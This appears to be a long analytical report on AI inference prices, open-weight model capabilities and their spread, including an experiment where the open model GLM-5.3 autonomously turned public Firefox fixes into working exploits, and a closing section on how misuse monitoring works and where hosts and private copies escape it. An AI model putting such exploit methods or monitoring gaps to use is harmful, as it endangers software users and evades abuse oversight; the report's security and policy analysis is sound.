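The next step removes the effect of competition by looking only at open-weight models. Closed models can carry large profit margins, which shrink when rivals appear. Gundlach and colleagues expect much thinner margins on open-weight models, because anyone can host them. Costs for these models fell 4.6-fold on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Finally, they assume the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year, and they divide by 1/0.7, or 1.43. They credit the remaining factor of about 3 to algorithmic progress.

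The table shows the split implied by their estimates. The competition factor is the trend for all models divided by the trend for open-weight models, and the first row is the product of the last three.

| Yearly fall in cost | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Competition | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Chips | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Remainder, credited to algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |

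On a logarithmic scale, the algorithmic remainder makes up 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and 48% on AIME. The estimates of 3.2 and 3.3 are less precise than their close agreement suggests, with 90% confidence intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9.

The choice of models matters even more. With every open-weight model included, the remainder is 1.9 on AIME and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond, so costs at a fixed GPQA Diamond score rose slightly after the hardware adjustment. The selection method for the main sample probably makes its trend steeper. It keeps an expensive early model because nothing before it was better and cheaper, but excludes an equally expensive later model with the same score. Gundlach and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that cost-conscious users pick the cheapest model for the performance they need, and that developers of other models may be aiming for speed or other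 abilities. Their method is a fair measure of what such users pay, but it doesn't show that a typical open-weight model gets three times as efficient each year.

The hardware adjustment is fairly robust. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar grew 45% a year from 2023 to 2025 before adjusting for inflation, and using that figure would leave almost the same remainder. But raw chip performance may understate how much better new hardware runs agents. An entry from November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, but its 8-bit computing capacity only 2.6-fold. If new hardware had caused a gap of that size in 2024–2025, the algorithmic remainder would shrink to about 1.8. However, better serving software may have caused part of the gap, and the estimate is for a later year.

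### Do open-weight prices reveal cost?

The figure of 3 also depends on the assumption that the cheapest price for an open-weight model tracks the cost of serving it. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explained that they use the lowest market price because developers often charge more for their own open models than other hosts do, and some hosts charge extra for speed. When a reader questioned the assumption, the researchers agreed that many hosts probably still set prices with fast responses in mind.

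The method can work even if hosts make a profit. If they always charge 50% above cost, price falls at the same rate as cost. But a changing markup causes an error. If the typical markup shrank from 50% to zero over one year, prices would fall 1.5-fold without any technical progress, and the true algorithmic factor would be 2.1 instead of 3.2.

Markups on open-weight models can change. DeepSeek raised V4-Flash's prices in August 2026 without changing the model's attention design, and many other hosts seem to base their prices on DeepSeek's. These examples are from after the study period, but they suggest it is risky to treat any single year's price trend as a cost trend.

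Lower precision may cause a further error. The cheapest host may serve a 4-bit version of a model, while the benchmark score comes from a higher-precision version. The calculation would then pair the low price with a score that the 4-bit version might not reach.

Subsidies could also exaggerate the fall. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, Nils H. Lehr pointed out that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so falling prices are only partly due to better technology. This probably affects companies such as OpenAI more than hosts that sell other developers' models.

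### A decomposition that adds up to more than 100%

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports a very different split, attributing 103.7% of the fall in cost to a productivity residual and −0.9% to hardware. He concludes that software and architecture drove the decline.

Figures above 100% can arise in growth accounting, a method the economist Robert Solow introduced in 1957. The method subtracts the measured contributions of inputs such as labor and capital, and what remains is the residual. If an input becomes more expensive while the product becomes cheaper, that input's contribution is negative, and the residual must exceed 100% to offset it.

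For example, suppose token prices fall 600-fold, as in Du's comparison of GPT-3 in 2020 with Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, while the hourly rent of a GPU rises 6%. On a logarithmic scale, the rent accounts for −0.9% of the fall. A newer GPU also generates far more tokens per hour, but a calculation that counts only the rent includes that improvement in the residual. Hardware would seem to contribute nothing even if faster chips had caused a large part of the fall.

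It is unclear whether Du's figure arose this way, because the paper doesn't show the inputs or the calculation. The two percentages also add up to 102.8%. Du's production model includes labor and energy, which could account for the remaining −2.8%, but he reports no figures for them.

Other results in the paper make the split harder to accept. Du finds that competition began to drive price cuts in May 2024, soon after DeepSeek-V2 entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens. The residual would also include shrinking profit margins, so it can't consist entirely of better technology. His separate productivity index rises fourfold during 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year, although other studies found that prices kept falling fast in that period.

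Du's price trends don't hold capability constant either. He sorts models into tiers by price, and the "economy" tier covers everything below $0.50 per million input tokens. Prices in that tier halve every 1.1 years, which is less than a twofold fall each year. But a model that drops from $3 to $0.30 changes tiers, so the trend within each tier misses many of the largest price cuts.

The 103.7% figure is therefore not good evidence about architecture. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is more useful because they show each step and adjust for chip performance, but it is also a residual, so it includes the effects of everything they didn't measure.

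### What counts as algorithmic

Gundlach and colleagues define algorithmic progress broadly, as any technical improvement other than better hardware. Their earlier analysis sorts these improvements into two groups.

The first group reduces the number of active parameters a model needs to reach a given score. Developers can train a small model on more or better data, or use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They can also use a mixture-of-experts design.

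The second group lowers the cost of serving a model with a given number of active parameters. It includes storing numbers at lower precision, scheduling requests better, speculative decoding and grouped-query attention. Sparse attention, compressed caches and recurrent layers also belong to this group, since they mainly reduce the cost of using the context.

In data from mid-2025, the price per parameter had fallen relatively little for high-quality models. This suggests that most of the fall in these models' prices came from reductions in model size, and less came from attention design and serving software combined. But the data predate V3.2-Exp, so they don't cover most of the designs discussed in the earlier sections.

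The data in *The Price of Progress* end in November 2025, about two months after DeepSeek released its first model with DSA, so learned sparse attention could have had almost no effect on the factor of 3. Other attention designs may account for part of it, since grouped-query attention, MLA and sliding windows were already in use.

### How much attention design could explain

None of these studies separates the effect of attention design from that of other technical improvements. However, the share of serving cost that goes to attention at different context lengths gives an estimate of how much attention design could have contributed to the fall in price.

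The table uses the earlier example of DeepSeek-V3 with 256 simultaneous users and compares the savings with 5-fold and 13-fold yearly falls in price. The ceiling is the share of the fall that a new design would explain if it eliminated the cost of attention. The shares are logarithmic, so two successive twofold savings each count as half of a fourfold fall.

| Context (tokens) | Attention's share of memory traffic | Ceiling, 5-fold fall | Ceiling, 13-fold fall | DSA, 5-fold fall | DSA, 13-fold fall |
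| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 | 18% | 12% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| 32,768 | 47% | 39% | 25% | 31% | 19% |
| 131,072 | 78% | 94% | 59% | 71% | 44% |

These figures are rough because they cover only memory traffic during decode and assume that hosts pass on the whole saving. They also keep the number of users fixed, although a smaller cache would let a host serve more of them at once. DeepSeek estimates a 6- to 7-fold saving in decode at 128K tokens, so one change in attention could match or exceed a full year's 5-fold fall in price.

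Cheaper attention probably explains little of the fall in prices that researchers have measured so far. Questions on GPQA Diamond and AIME are short, so most of the context is the model's own reasoning. If a question and its reasoning come to about 8,000 tokens, even cutting the cost of attention to zero would explain only an eighth of a 5-fold fall in price. The share would be larger for models that reason at much greater length.

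Agents are different because they work with far more context. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, notes that long agent sessions strain the HBM available for the KV cache and reuse the same context repeatedly. Benchmarks that use single requests of fixed length don't test these conditions. Zhu and colleagues recorded a median of 119,000 cached tokens in coding sessions. At that length, attention design could be one of the largest causes of falling costs.

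The price studies are also weakest on cached input, which makes up most of a coding agent's bill. Gundlach and colleagues left cached tokens out of their GPQA Diamond costs. For SWE-bench Verified, where cached tokens matter more, they used current cache prices because they had no historical ones. Between September 2025 and September 2026, DeepSeek's off-peak price for cached input fell 23-fold, from $0.07 to $0.003 per million tokens, while its output price fell less than threefold. Existing price indexes would not capture most of that change. It is uncertain how much of it came from the smaller cache, because DeepSeek had already charged $0.0028 on the older V4-Flash design.

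### The rising cost of the newest models

Although a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, each new record costs more to reach. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Newer models are larger and use more tokens per question. These estimates rest on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the rates are very uncertain.

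Higher spending also accounts for some of the apparent progress. In the main sample, performance on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast once the researchers controlled for cost. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified and AIME, where record scores rose 12% and 14% faster than scores at constant cost. On AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run could match what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier.

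Testing models can also be expensive. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models costs thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarizes a conference talk, says that a full set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.8 cost more than $4,000. The speaker named larger models and longer reasoning as causes, and added that agents may take 20 to 100 turns per task.

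### Will high inference costs persist?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that these rising costs will persist. In Epoch AI's summary of his argument, developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. Ord thinks this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for more tokens to get the benefit. This cost recurs with every use, unlike the cost of training.

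Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of compute. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer AIME problems raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for training raised it from about 33% to 66%. Matching the 60-point gain through training would take about 10,000 times as much compute, since each 100-fold increase adds only about 33 points.

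Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often need longer outputs and are expensive at first, but doubts that they stay expensive. If an AI system could first complete a task for $50,000, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Ord had also examined the cost of running models on tasks from the evaluation group METR, but only for models that were the best available at release, so his analysis couldn't show how much cheaper the same performance became later.

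Epoch AI considers the 10,000-fold figure uncertain as well. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on their compute axes, and better training methods could change the slope. In one study, an improved method gained more than twice as much from extra compute as an older one, although at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's training.

The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues supports both Ord and Epoch AI, because Ord is mainly concerned with the cost of new capabilities and Epoch AI with the cost of existing ones. Users who need only what last year's best model could do will probably pay much less this year, but those who always need the best model may pay more with each generation.

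Epoch AI also acknowledges that its trend could slow. Models below a certain size may never become good general agents, and heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle. Since distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks, the measured fall in price may overstate how quickly real work becomes cheaper.

Efficient attention eases the problem Ord describes, because it saves the most when outputs and sessions are long. But it doesn't reduce the number of tokens a task needs, so if a task needs 100 times as many tokens, generating them will still cost roughly 100 times as much.

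## How cheap open-weight models spread capabilities

Last year's level of performance now costs a fraction of what it did then. How widely this spreads advanced capabilities depends on who can get the models and how close they come to the best ones.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, studied what happens when training AI models becomes more efficient. In their model, performance p depends on the money i that a developer spends on computing for training:

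p = f(i)

Better chips and algorithms raise f at every level of spending. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys better performance than before (the performance effect).

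Suppose a big AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual all want a model with some new ability. As efficiency improves, the big company can get one first, then the firm, and finally the individual. By then, the same efficiency gains have helped the big company get a better model (the performance effect), so it stays ahead even as abilities spread.

Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to extend their advantage by spending more each year and keeping some of their methods secret. The advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so extra computing power gained the leaders almost nothing while everyone else caught up. The researchers reason similarly that the biggest spenders will probably encounter dangerous abilities first, which gives society a limited time to prepare before others have them too.

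### From training to serving

The paper covers only training efficiency, and in its basic model, actors can use only the AI models they train themselves. Sparse attention and compressed caches mainly make models cheaper to run, so the two effects may work differently.

The decision to release a model affects access more than efficiency does. Once a developer has paid for training and published the weights, other people can use the model for cents per task. Access therefore jumps on the day of release instead of widening gradually. Cheaper serving then lets each user do more with the model, but it doesn't provide access to models that their owners keep private.

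The performance effect partly applies to open-weight models. The same budget buys more attempts at a problem, longer reasoning or a larger model, and OpenAI's o1 charts suggest that extra computing at answer time can raise scores a great deal. But everyone who runs an open-weight model has the same weights, so a rich user's advantage is mostly the ability to run more of it, such as a thousand agents instead of one. An actor who wants to do something no open model can do usually needs a better model. Closed developers can also copy published attention designs, while open developers have to work out for themselves what closed developers keep secret.

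This reasoning implies that open models will keep improving but stay somewhat behind closed ones, which matches the evidence so far. We can't infer from it how far behind they will be. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert finds it surprising that the closed models' lead hasn't grown, since their developers have much more computing power.

### How far behind are open models?

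Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of this lag for general ability, hacking and reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index from Artificial Analysis. Another analysis, covering 17 benchmarks, distinguishes tests with public questions from tests with private ones.

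| Measure | Date | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General index, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| General index, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General index, Raschka | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
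| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |

Some of the variation comes from the date on which the lag is measured. Raschka counts from the day a closed model first reached the score of today's best open model, so the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. If the next leading open model arrived 90 days after K3.1 Pro and also started 64 days behind, the lag would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109, or about three and a half months, which is close to Epoch AI's average of four months. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3.

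The lag also varies by subject, and open models seem to trail by more than usual in hacking. AISI found that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released 4 months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly 7 months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Epoch AI's figure of 6–7 months is for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

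Private benchmarks probably show longer lags because developers can train, deliberately or not, on public questions and others like them. But private results may exaggerate the lag. Testers often keep their questions secret by running open models through independent hosts that promise not to store data, and a fault in a host's serving software can lower a model's score.

A lag estimated from a single model is also imprecise, and averages over several models are steadier. In Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months before Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), released three days after it.

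Open models may lag further behind closed ones in real work than on benchmarks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ranked Kimi K3 above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work at SemiAnalysis. Lambert also finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, especially when a user keeps bringing new kinds of problems.

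It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. A 2024 Epoch AI report, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), put it at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, so it is almost certainly shorter now. AISI's figure for hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues report that open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model but only 4.8 to 6 months to match the first strong agents. However, their comparison measures the time to match a fixed target, while closed developers keep improving their models. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

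### Four kinds of access

The easiest way to use an open-weight model is to buy tokens from a host, which requires no hardware and very little money. AISI compared pairs of models by their cost on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. The V4-Pro figure predates DeepSeek's price rise in August.

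Open weights don't guarantee a low price. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests on Kimi K3 cost $2,437, which was 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as GLM-5.2. K3 used about 130 million output tokens, roughly twice the median for other models.

A user who wants more control can rent a server and run the weights on it. In vLLM's examples, V4-Flash runs on four Nvidia B200 chips and V4-Pro on eight. The same numbers of the newer B300 also work. Four B200s have about 720 GB of HBM, and V4-Flash's weights take up 160 GB, so most of the memory is free for users' caches. A smaller server can also work, since Yotta Labs' minimum is two H200s.

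Owning a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and requires staff to maintain it. In return, the owner's data stay on the premises, and no provider can change or withdraw the model. Besides Nvidia's chips, V4 runs on Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's MLU chips through separate vLLM plugins, although vLLM's announcement doesn't include speeds for either.

Many organizations find self-hosting hard even when they can afford it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) includes a survey of 1,411 developers who use or have used open models. The most common difficulties were infrastructure costs (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and the complexity of deployment (23%). Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough.

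Consumer hardware is the cheapest way to run a model privately, but the model has to be small. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the best closed models by a year or less. The performance gap at any given time can still be large. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best model for a single GPU scored 23 points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best model for a single server scored 10 points below.

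The newer attention designs do little to change which models can run on home hardware, because they shrink the cache and a home user's main problem is the size of the weights. V4-Flash takes up 160 GB, far more than the 24 or 32 GB of memory on a consumer card. Qwen3.8-27B would fit, at about 13.5 GB with 4 bits per weight, and its recurrent layers leave more room for long contexts.

### Why low prices depend on sharing

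A team that wants to run V4.1-Flash privately could rent the eight-H100 server from the first section for $16 an hour, or about $11,700 for a full month. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, that would buy 130,000 of the example agent sessions from the section on prices. If the team needs only 3,000 sessions a month, it could buy them from DeepSeek for $270, so the private server would cost 43 times as much.

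Part of the difference comes from idle time. A private server costs the same when nobody is using it, while a host can fill quiet periods with other customers' work. The rest comes from batching, because a busy host can serve many users each time it reads the weights.

Smaller caches make sharing a server more worthwhile because each server can hold more sessions. The savings from newer attention designs therefore go mainly to hosts with many customers, and through them to people who buy tokens. A new release can even leave private users worse off. V4.1-Flash, for example, needs a bigger server than V4-Flash despite its smaller cache.

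Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one of the largest hosts, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. Even a model's developer can run short of capacity. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded what it could serve. Taboga takes this as proof that having good weights is not enough to provide a service.

### How much people use open models

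The best public data come from the marketplace OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that closed models processed about 70% of tokens on average in 2025. Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens grew from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks.

Open models have gained further since then. In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models by token volume had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. DeepSeek also overtook Google that month as the developer with the most requests, a position Google had held for 51 weeks.

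Open-weight models account for a much smaller share of spending than of tokens because their tokens are cheap. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) calculates from OpenRouter data up to April 2026 that they accounted for about 45% of tokens but only about 15% of spending. The spending share is a better guide to developers' income. How much work the models do is better measured by tokens, although some models use far more tokens than others for the same task.

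OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of the market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes them as mostly application developers who want to be able to switch models. OpenRouter's data leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts and AI developers' own products, such as ChatGPT, which probably makes open models look more popular than they are overall. But OpenRouter handled 164 trillion tokens a week in October 2026, less than Fireworks' August rate of about 280 trillion, so it also misses a lot of traffic to open models.

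Taboga reports that use of closed models grew alongside use of open ones in the eighteen months after DeepSeek released R1, and that demand for AI chips didn't fall. In Mozilla's survey, half of developers used both kinds, 29% used only open models and 21% only closed ones.

### Who benefits

Some of the clearest benefits go to people commercial providers are unlikely to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. The broadcaster's license keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. Farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

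These examples depend on openness and, in the cassava case, on small size. Efficient attention probably contributed little to them, since none obviously requires a long context. Cheap long-context models should matter more for the repetitive office and software work where Lambert expects open models to gain ground. A company that runs the same process thousands of times a day may not need the best model, and it can test a cheaper one thoroughly on that process.

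Open weights also help safety research. AISI points out that some of its research requires access to a model's weights, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

The economic value of open-weight models is hard to estimate. *Beyond the Binary* finds few studies of it and relies on related cases, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Software is an imperfect comparison because it costs almost nothing to copy and run, while every answer from a large model uses time on expensive chips.

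### Turning Firefox fixes into attacks

The abilities that make open models useful can also help criminals. In fall 2026, Epoch AI tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in August. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model attacked the Firefox browser through the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers.

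Firefox is open source, so its developer, Mozilla, publishes fixes in the code before it ships them, describing them as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to the flaws. In *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that researchers gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and all the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't shipped yet, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. Its goal was to create a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

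GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Such an attack could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

The $1,000 cost excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 more, and all failed. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might still succeed on Chrome.

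The six successes are also less independent than they look. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second, undisclosed flaw in addition to the one revealed by the fix. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on October 27. Later versions should therefore be harder to attack, and the experiment doesn't show how often the model would succeed without that flaw.

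### Price, capability or skill?

High prices don't seem to be what held attackers back. In The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*, Anthropic's security team estimates that one person with a frontier model could turn a month's worth of fixes into attacks for "a few thousand dollars". A well-funded criminal group could easily afford that, and the cost per attack is perhaps no higher than what Epoch AI paid.

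Sparse attention probably wasn't decisive either. GLM-5.3 uses DSA, which cuts memory traffic by about 68% at 131,072 tokens in the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example. If the whole cost of an attack scaled with memory traffic, the $1,000 run would have cost about $3,000 with full attention. The extra $2,000 would hardly deter anyone planning a single attack, but an increase of that size on every run would matter to someone planning hundreds.

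Capability was a much tighter limit. Spending $100,000 on Chrome achieved nothing, apparently because the model wasn't good enough with the instructions it had. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that no model could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own until April 2026. The first that could, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was available only to selected defenders. In Anthropic's tests, it built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. Five months after its announcement, Fasano and colleagues concluded that an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had similar abilities. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

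Before such models existed, human skill was the main limit. Anthropic's team writes that few people had the expertise to work out a flaw from its fix. Epoch AI designed its experiment to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, and the model did the expert work of choosing the flaws and building the attack. However, skilled researchers with a large budget set up the experiment. The models have replaced the scarcest skill, but a beginner would still have to build a comparable setup and get victims to visit the page.

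Once a model is good enough for a particular attack, it matters little to the attacker that the model is a few months behind the frontier. It matters more to ordinary customers, who compare each model with the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within twelve weeks of its early growth period, mostly because rivals release newer models. An old open-weight model may have few paying users left and still be useful for attacking software that hasn't been updated.

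### What the same prices give defenders

Defenders can buy the same work at the same price. The six Firefox versions came out over about 40 days, so at that rate, attacking every new version at $1,000 each would cost Mozilla about $55,000 a year, plus the cost of setting up the tests. Mozilla could also run these attacks before publishing its fixes, a head start that no outside attacker has.

Defenders have already used AI to find many software flaws. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Pilz and colleagues suggested that leaders use this kind of head start to defend with their best models. AISI also treats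 the capability lag as time to prepare, and estimates that it is now only 4 to 7 months.

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the technology favors defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. Epoch AI's experiment exploited the delay before fixes reach users, since every fix that Mozilla published early gave the model a clue. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to shorten the time that fixes spend in test versions.

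Browser makers can do this more easily than most. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about how well other defenders can keep up. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Cheap tokens help a hospital find its weak points, but it still needs staff to test and install updates without interrupting care.

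## Monitoring use when many hosts run the same model

If only one company serves a model, it can monitor how people use the model and cut off those who do harm with it. Once the weights are public, each host sees only its own customers, and there may be no one monitoring a person who runs a private copy. Low prices also make monitoring harder, because checking a conversation can cost more than generating it.

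### What monitoring consists of

Providers start monitoring use at the account level. They usually know a customer's email address, payment details and IP address, and some ask for more. In 2026 Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity, for example before using certain capabilities, according to copies of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*.

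Most screening of conversations is automatic. Classifiers, models trained to recognize harmful content, check users' requests and also check the answers before or after delivery. Anthropic also uses tools that summarize large numbers of conversations so its staff can look for patterns. When something looks suspicious, investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who is behind the account. They then ban the accounts involved and use their findings to improve safeguards. Some leads come from outside partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page.

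Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or 10.6% of those appealed, up from 3.3% in the second half of 2025. A ban can follow any breach of Anthropic's rules, including use from an unsupported country, so the total is a poor measure of how many people tried something dangerous. Few banned users appealed, so the overall error rate is unknown.

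### Who can see what

The table compares five ways of using a model.

| Route | Who can read the prompts | Who knows the customer | Who can cut off access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Independent host | Host | Host | Host |
| Routing service | Router and the host it picks | Router, and sometimes the host | Router or host |
| Rented server | Customer | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
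| Private hardware | Owner | Perhaps the seller of the chips | Nobody |

Routing services such as OpenRouter, which Saturn Cloud's *Inference Provider Comparison Report* calls aggregators, can see one customer's requests across many models. The company hosting a model may know only that a request came from the router. On a rented server, the cloud provider controls the machine but normally sees only billing records, network traffic and how heavily the chips are used.

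The developer of an open-weight model doesn't appear in the last four rows. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts open models, tells customers that it never sends their data to the model's creator, whereas DeepSeek's rules on retention and training apply to customers who use DeepSeek's own API. If DeepSeek bans someone for misuse, that person can still use any other host.

Closed models come with their developer's rules even when another company sells access. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud must follow Anthropic's usage policy and its list of supported countries, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. DigitalOcean, which also sells access to Claude, requires customers who use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 to agree that their prompts and answers will be stored for 30 days for safety reviews. If a customer switches from Fable to an open model on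 the same service, Anthropic's monitoring no longer covers their use.

### What hosts keep

Hosts of open models often promise to keep as little customer data as possible. According to DeepInfra's *Data privacy* page, the company holds prompts in memory only while it processes a request, and generally logs only details such as the request's cost and settings. It reserves the right to log a small portion of requests for debugging or security. DeepInfra's *Terms of Service* (2026) make "Zero Data Retention" a contractual commitment that overrides its other policies, except for records needed to detect or investigate fraud, security incidents and abuse. DeepInfra also forbids customers from using its service for malware or illegal purposes, and can suspend those who do.

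Practice varies widely between two smaller services. The University of Tartu's AI service logs data including IP address, model, time and number of tokens, but not prompts or answers, according to its *Terms of Use*. AI Power Grid spreads requests over a network of separate machines, whose operators can briefly see the text, according to a 2025 copy of its *Use and Privacy Policy*. Each machine may handle too few of a user's requests for its operator to notice a pattern.

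| Service | Prompts and answers | Use for finding abuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable through DigitalOcean | Stored for 30 days | Safety reviews |
| Other Claude models through DigitalOcean | Deleted after use, with exceptions for malicious use and legal duties | Anthropic may run risk classifiers |
| OpenAI models through DigitalOcean | Left out of abuse-monitoring logs | Not stated |
| Open models at DigitalOcean | Not stored for ordinary requests | Evidence of violations in batch jobs kept for up to a year |
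| DeepInfra | Deleted after use, with some exceptions | May keep records to investigate abuse |
| University of Tartu | Not logged | Uses account and traffic data |

A host can screen text without storing it by running a classifier on prompts while they are in memory. DeepInfra's terms would allow it to keep records of abuse, but it is unclear from them how much DeepInfra looks for abuse. If a host doesn't store conversations, investigators can't later check what a suspicious customer did last month.

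The data-privacy pages of DeepInfra and DigitalOcean don't mention identity checks, although hosts may do them at sign-up. Customers who choose an independent host to keep their data away from the developer probably see short retention as an advantage. Competition may therefore discourage monitoring even if it costs hosts nothing.

### What central monitoring has caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products. The group targeted about 50 organizations, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. In another, a single French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties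 and media organizations.

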